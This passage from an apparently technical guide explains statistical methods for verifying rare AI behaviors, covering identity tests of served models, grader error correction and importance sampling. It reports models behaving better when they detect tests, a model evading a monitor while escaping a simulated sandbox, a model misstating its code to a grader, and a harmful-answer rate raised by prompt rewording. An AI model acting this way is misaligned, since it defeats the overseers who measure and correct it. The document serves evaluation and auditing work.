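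Scenarios in the same kind of sandbox share a weakness, so running each of the 1,700 scenarios once may also give fewer than 1,700 independent observations. A verifier can allow for this by averaging the results for each kind of sandbox and treating those averages as the data. With only 26 averages, the interval will be wide, which is appropriate if the claim is meant to cover other kinds of sandbox.

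OpenAI's test set in the Times case has the same structure, with more than 68,000 outputs about 710 works, or roughly 96 per work. If a model either copies a given work readily or never copies it, the outputs amount to only 710 observations, and finding no copying rules out only that the model copies more than about 1 in 240 works. The UK institute's 43 runs are a more extreme example because they all used one exercise. They provide a fair amount of evidence about Mythos 5 in that exercise, but count as only one observation about cybersecurity exercises in general.

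Even a huge number of transcripts may contain very few independent events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems. Treated as independent events, these give a rate of about 8 per billion, with an exact interval from 2 to 21 per billion. But all four happened in evaluations that one outside partner had built, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet while their instructions said they had no access. Another such mistake could produce several more incidents at once, which the interval doesn't account for. The denominator is also far too large, because the search deliberately included many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity. Three of the four incidents had come from an earlier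 scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, a rate of about 1 in 47,000.

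## Check that the samples and their labels can be trusted

The sample sizes above assume that the outputs come from the model in dispute and that the grader labels every one correctly. But a developer might let the verifier test a safer model than the one its customers use, or a hosting company might run a cheaper version of the model it advertises without saying so. And if a behavior occurs in one output in a million and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand harmless outputs for every real case.

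### Why plain samples can't confirm a model's identity

Suppose the verifier has a reference copy of the model, such as weights the developer published or deposited with an auditor, and wants to know whether a service runs the same model. Statisticians call this identity testing. The verifier knows one distribution, P, but can only draw samples from the other, Q, and must decide whether Q equals P or differs from it by at least ε in total variation distance.

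The number of samples needed depends on the number of possible outcomes, N. Suppose P gives all N outcomes the same probability, while Q uses only half of them, and the verifier doesn't know which half. The total variation distance is 1/2, which is large, yet a single sample from Q looks just like a sample from P. The verifier learns something only when an outcome repeats. Among s samples there are about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N under P and 2/N under Q, so repeats are unlikely under either until s is around √N. (The same arithmetic makes it likely that two people in a room of 23 share a birthday.) In general, identity testing takes on the order of √N/ε² samples.

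A few hundred samples are enough for 10,000 outcomes and a large ε, but text would require impractically many. If a model chose between just two equally likely tokens at each of 500 positions, N would be 2^500 and √N would be about 2 × 10^75. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite this barrier in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* as a reason to study stronger kinds of access. Real models favor some texts over others, which helps, but a model that writes 500-token stories at random will practically never write the same one twice.

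The tests for a single behavior avoid the problem because the grader gives every text one of two labels, so N is 2 regardless of the text's length.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Practical identity tests are designed to detect the kinds of differences that providers are likely to introduce, rather than every possible difference. The most common kind providers introduce is quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and money.

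Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a kernel two-sample test, where the kernel is a formula that scores how similar two texts are. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The auditor takes about 10 answers per prompt from the service and 10 from the reference copy, for 25 prompts, and computes

D = (average agreement within the service's answers) + (average agreement within the reference answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two groups).

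If both groups come from the same model, an answer from the service agrees with a reference answer as often as two reference answers agree with each other, and D is close to zero. The auditor repeatedly compares the reference copy with itself to find out how large D can get by chance.

In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, this test had a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered by one company, that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if it matched the distribution of Meta's released weights at either of two common precisions, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A failure doesn't prove the company swapped the model, since a bug in how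 it handles the sampling settings also changes the distribution.

A pass is even weaker evidence about rare behavior. With this kernel, D estimates the squared difference in how often each token appears at each position, summed over all tokens and positions. If someone altered a model to give a harmful answer one time in a million, each frequency would change by at most one in a million and each squared difference by at most 10⁻¹², and no test on 250 answers could detect the alteration.

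Later work found that the test also misses much larger changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried it on three small models and their quantized versions. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the false-alarm rate. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter models, but its power fell to about 5% again if the provider answered only 20% of queries with the quantized version. Simpler checks failed too. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version did no better than guessing. Comparing answers word for word under greedy decoding didn't work either, because over 100 prompts the services' outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy.

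A provider can also cheat by recognizing the audit and routing its queries to the genuine model. Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual and can reveal the audit, so Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once and use prompts from real conversations.

1. For each of 100 prompts, take one answer from the service and 100 from the reference copy.
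2. Give each answer a score. At every position, find where the chosen token stands in the reference model's list of next tokens, from most to least likely, and average the logarithms of these ranks.
3. Find where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers when all are in order of score.
4. Repeat for every prompt and test whether these places are spread evenly from bottom to top, as they should be if the two models are the same.

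Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. For a 4-bit version of Gemma, the rank-based test had an average power of 39% and the kernel test 21%. For services that secretly added a prompt to make the model ignore its safety training, the rank-based test's average power was 86% to 90%. It also detected a single round of fine-tuning on 500 examples. But neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

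A missing space can be enough to cause a false alarm in an equality test. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer, and the kernel test flagged the service every time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test did not flag the service even with the space missing. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the rank-based test against a provider who knows how it works. Like the kernel test, it needs a trustworthy reference copy of the model, so an outsider can't use it on a model whose weights are secret.

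Even an honest service may change while the verifier is sampling. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that an endpoint's behavior can shift while its provider believes it is serving the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months that found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The method uses the probabilities of a single token, and a year of monitoring costs $0.14, compared with $146 for the kernel test. For services that don't return token probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model then visibly changes how often each one appears. A verifier whose test takes weeks can run checks like these alongside it to avoid pooling outputs from before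 and after a change.

### Measuring the distance with token probabilities

A verifier who can read token probabilities doesn't have to wait for texts to repeat. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the exact probability of the whole text, and the verifier can do this for both models. The total variation distance is the total amount by which P exceeds Q, summed over all texts, which can be rewritten as

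TV(P, Q) = the average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over texts x drawn from P.

So the verifier draws texts from P, computes both probabilities for each, and averages the results. Every result lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies just as it does to yes-or-no labels. The same 18,400 samples are enough for a margin of 0.01, regardless of the number of possible texts.

Price and colleagues measure the work in queries, where one query is a request for information about a model's next token after a given start. In the table below, n is the length of the text in tokens and ε is the permitted error in the distance. K is the largest number of tokens available to the model at any step, and σ is the typical relative error in a reported probability. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

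| What the verifier can get | Queries that are enough | Queries that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of the next token (prefix access) | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² |
| Exact token probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² |
| Noisy token probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² |

With exact probabilities, 500-token texts and ε = 0.01, their method takes about 28 million queries. Prefix access takes far more because the verifier has to estimate each token's probability from repeated draws, and most long texts contain at least one unlikely token. In the texts that Price and colleagues generated, the least likely token typically had a probability of about 0.0008, so the verifier would need over a thousand draws at that position to see it once or twice. On an artificial example with a known answer, sampling took roughly 600 times as many queries as exact probabilities to reach the same accuracy.

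Noise in the probabilities pushes the estimate up. If you compare a model with itself using slightly wrong probabilities, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is no longer exactly 1, and the formula counts the shortfalls below 1 without subtracting the excesses above 1. This creates a noise floor, a positive estimated distance between a model and an independent copy of itself. Averaging repeated readings of the same probability lowers the floor. Errors build up along the text, so the number of readings needed at each position grows with the text's length, which explains the n² in the table.

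Price and colleagues showed this with different software routines for one step of a model's calculation. As they averaged more readings, the measured distance between two settings that turned out to use the same routine kept shrinking toward the noise floor, while the distance between two different routines settled at a positive value.

They also compared vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Each ran the same weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens from a prompt asking for a story about a robot learning to paint. The total variation distance between the two programs' output distributions was 0.586, so someone who knew both distributions exactly could look at one story and correctly name the program that produced it 79% of the time. Noise can't explain this, because repeated readings of a probability differed by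 only about 0.03%.

The two programs use the same weights but do the arithmetic in slightly different ways, which accounted for half of the distance between them. For a typical token, their probabilities differed by about 5%. If those differences were independent, they would multiply to a factor of about three over 500 tokens. The other half of the distance came from a sampling setting that restricted each program to its 20 most likely next tokens. If one program chose a token that was not on the other's list, the whole text had probability zero under the other program. The distance fell to 0.45 with lists of 100 tokens and rose to 0.86 with lists of five. It also varied with the prompt and was only 0.37 for a coding task.

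The scoring method can also distort the result. SGLang's built-in function for computing the probability of a finished text assigned zero probability to 37% of the texts that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues had to replay each text token by token through the normal generation process to get the right probabilities.

A distance of 0.586 therefore isn't evidence of a swapped model. It also doesn't show that the two programs differ on the disputed behavior, because both could produce harmful answers at the same rate and only word them differently.

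### Proof of which weights ran

To transfer a result from the reference copy to the service, the verifier needs to bound the distance between them, τ, which limits how far any rate can differ. For a claim about a rate of one in a million, τ has to be below 10⁻⁶, because otherwise the service's rate could be double the reference copy's. Putting ε = 10⁻⁶ into the formula for exact token probabilities gives on the order of n × 10¹² queries, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for texts of 500 tokens. Sampling the service directly would take only 3 million outputs, by the 3/p rule.

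In principle, the verifier could use far fewer samples. The n × 10¹² figure applies to estimating a distance that could have any value, but the verifier only needs to confirm that the distance is practically zero. If the distance is 10⁻⁶ or more, at least one in a million texts drawn from P must be more likely under P than under Q. With exact probabilities, 3 million texts without a single mismatch would therefore give 95% confidence that the distance is below 10⁻⁶. However, two honest services that run the same weights on different software will give different probabilities for nearly every text, so both would fail this test almost immediately. The test also relies on the service to report the probabilities it samples from. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could return the correct probabilities only when it detects an audit.

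For rare behavior, then, the verifier should look for proof of which weights ran, on what software and with what settings. The most practical option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify what code and data it has loaded. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a single Nvidia H100 running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. With a single user, throughput fell by 15% and the wait rose by 9%. The verifier then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider still has to agree to use the system. The certificates must also cover ordinary traffic, because a certificate for the test session alone doesn't establish what customers get.

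Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware, but they have been very slow to generate. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. An untrusted prover who knows the whole distribution can reduce the verifier's work, though with a tradeoff that depends on the kind of access.

### Models that behave differently when tested

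Even a certificate for the right weights doesn't guarantee that test results apply to real use, because the same model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. To a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

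A model may also notice a test without being told. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

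Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its test runs as tests, behaves perfectly in those, and behaves in the rest as it would in real use. The measured rate of misbehavior will then be a tenth of the real rate. Drawing more samples only makes the verifier more confident in the wrong number, and comparing the service with a reference copy won't help, because both have the same weights.

The verifier can reduce the problem by drawing prompts from real traffic instead of writing them. This works well for ordinary conversations, since a replayed question looks the same as a live one. It is harder for agents that use tools, because the verifier has to simulate the websites, files and colleagues the agent deals with, and any of these may look fake. For fairly common behaviors, the verifier can run the same tasks with and without a sign that they are tests, as peralice did. If the two rates differ,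 the verifier should report neither as the rate in real use. For one-in-a-million behaviors, this comparison would take millions of runs with the sign and millions without it.

### When false flags outnumber real cases

If the samples are sound, the labels still need checking. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean outputs it flags.

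Suppose the target behavior has a true rate of 10⁻⁵, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 10⁻³. Such a grader would be excellent for most purposes. A million outputs will contain about 10 real cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 9 | 1 |
| Clean outputs | 1,000 | 998,990 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If the verifier reported the share of flagged outputs as the rate, the estimate would be about one in 1,000, a hundred times too high.

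In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem, which also affects medical screening for rare diseases. Let f be the share of outputs flagged, s the sensitivity and u the false-positive rate. Flags come from real cases at rate s and from clean outputs at rate u, so f = s × rate + u × (1 − rate). Solving for the rate gives

rate = (f − u) / (s − u).

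In the example, (0.001009 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00001, which is correct. But the verifier had to subtract two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one causes a large error in the answer. The number of flags in a million outputs varies by about 32 from sample to sample, while the real cases contribute only 9 flags.

The false-positive rate, u, is a worse problem, because the verifier has to estimate it. If people check 100,000 clean outputs and find that the grader flagged 100 of them, the 95% range for u is roughly 0.0008 to 0.0012. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from a negative number to 23 times the true value. Estimating u precisely enough to get the corrected rate within about 10% would take a billion clean outputs with reliable labels. The sensitivity matters much less, since changing it from 90% to 80% would change the corrected rate by only about an eighth.

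### Correcting a grader with a small human-labeled set

When the behavior is common, a few hundred or a few thousand human labels can effectively correct for a grader's errors. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced one way to do this, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The grader labels a large sample, and people label a small random part of it. The estimate is the grader's average over the large sample, plus the average of the human label minus the grader's label over the small part. If the human labels are right, the estimate has no systematic error, however bad the grader is. A better grader makes the estimate more precise.

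Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs, and the grader disagrees with people on 5% of all runs. With 1,000 human labels and a very large number of grader labels, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. With the human labels alone, the standard error would be nearly 1.3 points, and the verifier would need about 3,200 human labels to bring it down to 0.7.

In 2025 Chungpa Lee and colleagues adapted the Rogan-Gladen correction to model graders. Their intervals account for the uncertainty in both of the grader's error rates, which are estimated from a small labeled set. The paper also gives a procedure for dividing the human labels between real cases and clean outputs.

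These methods remain valid for rare behavior, but their intervals become too wide to be useful. In the one-in-100,000 example, the grader and the human labels disagree on about one output in 1,000. With 10,000 human labels, the standard error of the correction is about 0.0003, or 32 times the true rate. Most random sets of 10,000 outputs wouldn't contain any real cases, so the verifier needs to choose which outputs people look at.

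### Reviewing flags and looking for missed cases

A good first step is to review every flag by hand. The example has about 1,009 flags, which would take one person about 34 hours at two minutes each. The review removes the false positives and leaves nine confirmed cases, so the verifier no longer needs to know the grader's false-positive rate.

Reviewers have to be very accurate, though. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, they add ten false cases to the nine real ones, so it is worth having a second person check each confirmation. Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a correct flag. When peralice skimmed the runs in which a grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the model's explanations were convincing enough that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misstated which numbers its code used.

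Someone also has to read outputs that the grader did not flag, because reviewing the flags can't reveal the cases it missed. By the 3/p rule, ruling out a rate of missed cases above 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs with no real cases among them. At two minutes each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Even then, the verifier could only say that the overall rate is below about 27 per million, because the exact upper limit for the nine confirmed cases is 17 per million and the missed cases could add another 10. Lowering the limit on missed cases to one in a million would take 3 million unflagged outputs.

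Measuring the grader's sensitivity on known cases takes less work. If the grader catches 180 of 200 known cases, its sensitivity is about 90%, so nine confirmed cases in the samples imply a total of about ten. AISI used a similar method to measure how often models cheated in its evaluations. It revised its model grader several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how many cases the grader missed by testing it on examples found by hand. It still described its results as lower bounds. That caution is justified because the examples people find may be the ones that are easiest to detect.

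Sensitivity also depends on the model that produced the outputs. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. But a verifier who assumed the monitor was as sensitive to Mythos 5.2's escapes as to an older model's would have badly underestimated how many it missed. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, say that some properties that make models easy to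 monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

Another option is to use two graders and compare the cases they catch. Suppose the first catches nine real cases, the second catches eight, and seven are on both lists. The first grader caught seven of the second's eight, so its estimated sensitivity is 7/8, or about 88%. Dividing its nine cases by 7/8 gives an estimated total of about 10.3. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in the next catch have marks. The method requires only one more round of reviewing flags, but it assumes that the graders miss cases independently. Two language models will often miss the same subtle case, which makes the estimated total too low.

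If the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, reviewers can concentrate on unflagged outputs that scored close to the threshold. This saves a lot of work if the missed cases had fairly high scores. To keep the estimate unbiased, the verifier must give every output a known, nonzero chance of review and weight each missed case found by one over that chance. But a single case with a very low score could then have a weight of many thousands and dominate the estimate.

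For verbatim copying, as in the Times case, the grader can be a simple text-matching program. A person could check the 24 reported cases in the chat logs in a few hours. Missed cases are harder to rule out. If OpenAI's redactions removed a name from the middle of a copied passage, the program might find two short matches instead of one long one, both below the threshold.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows the difficulty at full scale. Anthropic says it first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but that is weak evidence of high sensitivity, since the exact interval goes down to 40%. An earlier, narrower search had missed a group of transcripts with internet access, including one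 of the four incidents. To be 95% sure that fewer than ten incidents remained in the 472 million transcripts that the scan set aside, someone would have to review about a quarter of them.

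## Estimate a rare output of a given prompt with fewer samples

Ruling out a one-in-a-million behavior on a single prompt takes 3 million ordinary samples, even with a perfect grader. A verifier who can read token probabilities can use methods that need fewer samples, or none if the target behavior is one exact text.

### The probability of one exact text

Suppose the parties disagree about how often a model continues a prompt with a particular passage, word for word. The verifier runs the model once on the prompt followed by the passage and reads off the probability of each token in the passage. The product of these probabilities, p, is the probability of the whole passage, and it shrinks quickly with length. Fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each give 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

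From p, the verifier can work out how many attempts a copy would take. The chance of at least one copy in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to a chosen chance c gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 1 in 300, it takes about 900 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting at least one copy. If the parties in the Times case had the prompts and the 2023 model, they could calculate this number instead of arguing about it.

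Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed this calculation to replace the usual test, which checks only the greedy output. In one of their examples, Pythia 12B had a 16.2% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage from its training data, but greedy decoding missed it. The correct token at one position was only the second most likely, and the greedy text diverged from there. Random sampling would take about six attempts on average to produce the passage, and 14 attempts would give a 90% chance of producing it at least once. Hayes and colleagues also drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the formula.

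Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the calculation to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They slid a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and computed the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of 87% per token. Models almost never assign such a high probability to a long passage unless they have memorized it.

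Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced an almost perfect copy of the whole book without random sampling. All 14 models simply continue a text, so these figures don't show how often a chatbot would copy a book in reply to an ordinary question.

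### Adding up the texts that count

Few disputes are about one exact text. A passage with one comma changed still counts as a copy, so the rate of copying is the sum of the probabilities of all texts close enough to the original. There are too many of these to check each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10^12 texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places.

Most near-copies of a passage have a negligible probability, so the verifier can look for the few that matter. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) does this with a beam search. The search extends each of the 20 or so most probable beginnings by every likely next token, keeps the 20 or so most probable results, and repeats until the texts are complete. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama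 model had a 14.3% chance of producing an exact copy. Two near-copies had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of an exact or near-exact copy was at least 35.8%.

The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, while reliably estimating a 0.1% rate by sampling would take around 100,000 samples. With the search, the measured share of Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 32B reproduces at least one time in a thousand rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

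Adding up the probabilities of listed texts gives only a lower bound, because the list may be incomplete. If the sum exceeds 1%, it refutes a claim of "at most 1%" with no statistical error, but a smaller sum can't confirm the claim. To show by listing that harmful answers have a rate below one in a million, the verifier would need to list harmless answers with a total probability above 99.9999%, which is infeasible for answers longer than a few words. Listing also works poorly for behaviors such as "gives useful instructions for a weapon", which a model can carry out in countless wordings, each with a tiny probability.

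### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a behavior that has too many possible wordings to list. The verifier samples outputs from a proposal model, which shows the behavior more often than the original model does, and weights them to correct for the difference.

Write P(x) for the real model's probability of output x, Q(x) for the proposal's, and h(x) for the grader's label, 1 or 0. The real model's rate is

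R = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing, but the second sum is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. So the verifier draws n outputs from Q, gives each a weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and averages w(x) × h(x). Each term has an expected value of exactly R, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every harmful output the real model can. (R here is the rate at which the grader flags the real model's outputs, so weighting does nothing about the grader's mistakes.)

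Suppose the real rate is 1 in 10,000, and the proposal makes every harmful output 2,000 times more likely. One in five of its outputs is then harmful, and each of those has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 draws, the verifier expects 100 harmful outputs, which gives an estimate of 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would take 1.25 million outputs to reach the same standard error.

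The ideal proposal is Q*(x) = P(x) × h(x) / R. It produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the real model does, so every weight equals R and a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build it without already knowing R, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of an estimate into two parts:

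(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the proposal's own rate of harmful outputs. The first part is large if the proposal seldom misbehaves. The second depends on χ², which measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different harmful outputs, and is zero if it multiplies them all by the same factor. A proposal that misbehaves constantly, but in its own peculiar way, can therefore be worse than no proposal.

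### Steered models as proposals

In a 10,000-sample experiment, Angell and colleagues found harmful answers that greedy decoding had missed. Repeated sampling also changed the ranking of models. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until there were about 1,000 samples per prompt. The researchers built proposal distributions so that auditors could estimate the rates of harmful answers with fewer samples.

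Their proposals are altered copies of the model under test. The researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove it while the model writes, which makes refusals less likely. A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often, but those answers are less like the ones the real model would give. Two further settings keep the proposal closer to the real model. One blends the two models' next-token probabilities at every step, and the other switches back to the real model after a set number of tokens.

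To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues drew outputs under many random combinations and reweighted the harmful ones to match their probabilities under the real model. They then picked the combination that made those weighted outputs most probable, which brings the proposal as close to the ideal one as its few settings allow. They did this on 10% of the prompts and used the resulting proposal for all the prompts.

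With 1,000 draws per prompt, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 draws were enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000. Similar proposals also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, on 20 harmless but leading questions each. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

The agreement with ordinary sampling is good evidence only for rates that 10,000 samples can measure. Even ten cases in 10,000 give an exact confidence interval as wide as 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out every prompt on which ordinary sampling found nothing. Some of the published estimates are far lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one prompt on Phi-4, and no one has checked these against anything.

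Because these estimates need fewer samples, Angell and colleagues could also measure the effect of harmless rewording. They had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the prompts 25 times each. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in 8 million. One rewording, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", had an estimated rate of 28%. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high by chance, so the researchers also drew ordinary samples. On a subset of 100 prompts with 100 draws each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original prompts and 61% of the worst rewordings. A claimant or challenger could therefore make almost any model look safe or unsafe by choosing the wording.

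A badly tuned proposal can eliminate the savings in samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three kinds of harmful request with 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, its estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Their proposals gave harmful answers about as rarely as the real model did (2.3% of the time against 2.6% in the first category), so they did little to make those answers more common. In that category, five runs of ordinary sampling would have had a relative standard error of about 9%.

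The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. Long outputs are a problem because each sample's importance weight is a product of probability ratios, one per token. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% per token, independently, the samples' importance weights will typically differ from one another by a factor of around 20,000 after 10,000 tokens, a length that is not unusual for an agent's transcript. Switching back to the real model early avoids this, but only works for misbehavior that the first few tokens can start.

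### Working from the real model's own outputs

Physicists and chemists have long studied rare events by nudging a simulation toward them in small steps, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted their tools. Their example is TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and they asked how often it writes something very hard to read. Readability is a score φ(x), so they could aim at a series of tilted distributions,

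P_λ(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(−λ × φ(x)),

which favor higher or lower scores more strongly as λ moves away from zero. To sample from one of these, the program takes a story, cuts it at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to its score. Repeating this many times produces stories in the right proportions. The researchers then combined the stories from all the tilts with 200,000 ordinary ones and weighted everything back to the real model.

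With about 400 million tokens, as many as in 4.2 million ordinary stories, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude too low for ordinary sampling to reach. The stories that were hardest to read were full of repeated syllables, as in the name of one character, "Trurururu". Children's books don't contain such text, but the model gave it a high probability.

Because each story starts from the last one, the samples are not independent, and the program may never reach some kinds of story. Dorman and colleagues threw away the first 10% of each run, discarded runs that had not settled, and resampled whole runs to get 96% intervals. When they compared the results with those from half as many steps, some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly their own size, so those estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

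The method works without the model's weights, since the program only needs to fix the start of a text and sample the rest. However, it needs a score that rises gradually as the text gets closer to the behavior, so a yes-or-no label isn't enough. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities, it found no cases once the rate was below about 1 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues also start from the real model, but they intervene while it writes. Their program generates many answers in parallel and pauses every few tokens to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It copies answers in small groups, drops some from large ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. On a toxic-story task with a true rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary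 sampling. They grouped answers by the model's internal activity at first and by the grader's score later. Grouping by the grader's score alone did worse than ordinary sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic. Even the best versions were unreliable in a single run of 14,336 samples, because the estimate typically varied by more than the rate itself.

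### Using the tokens the model didn't pick

A model computes the probability of every possible next token before one is picked, but estimates from ordinary sampling don't use these probabilities. Suppose the verifier wants to estimate how often a certain single-token word appears in the answer. At each position, the verifier can read the probability that the word comes next, and add these probabilities up until the word appears or the answer ends. On average over many answers, this sum is exactly the rate. If the word has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ at each of 50 positions, a single answer gives an estimate of one in a million, even if the word doesn't appear in it.

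*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea. The method starts with a guess, called a potential, of how likely an unfinished text is to end up showing the behavior. The guess changes with every token, and the method averages that change over all the tokens the model could have picked instead of using the change from the token it did pick. This removes some of the randomness from the estimate. A perfect guess would remove all of it, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the guess is poor.

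How much this helps depends on how good the guesses are. For the frequency of set phrases, half of the 3,700 phrases in the main comparison needed only about 1.2% of the computation that ordinary sampling would take. For the chance that a detector recognizes a text as watermarked, the variance fell by a median of 36%. For measures of how far apart two closely related models are, the method was as precise as ordinary sampling with up to 17 times as many samples. Re and colleagues also applied the method to the readability estimates of Dorman and colleagues, with guesses learned from the samples. The variance fell by a median of 12%, equivalent to adding about 900,000 stories to the 6.7 million already sampled. This takes little extra work once the samples exist, but it doesn't greatly reduce the number needed. For behaviors that only a grader can recognize, a verifier should expect a reduction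 closer to this 12%.

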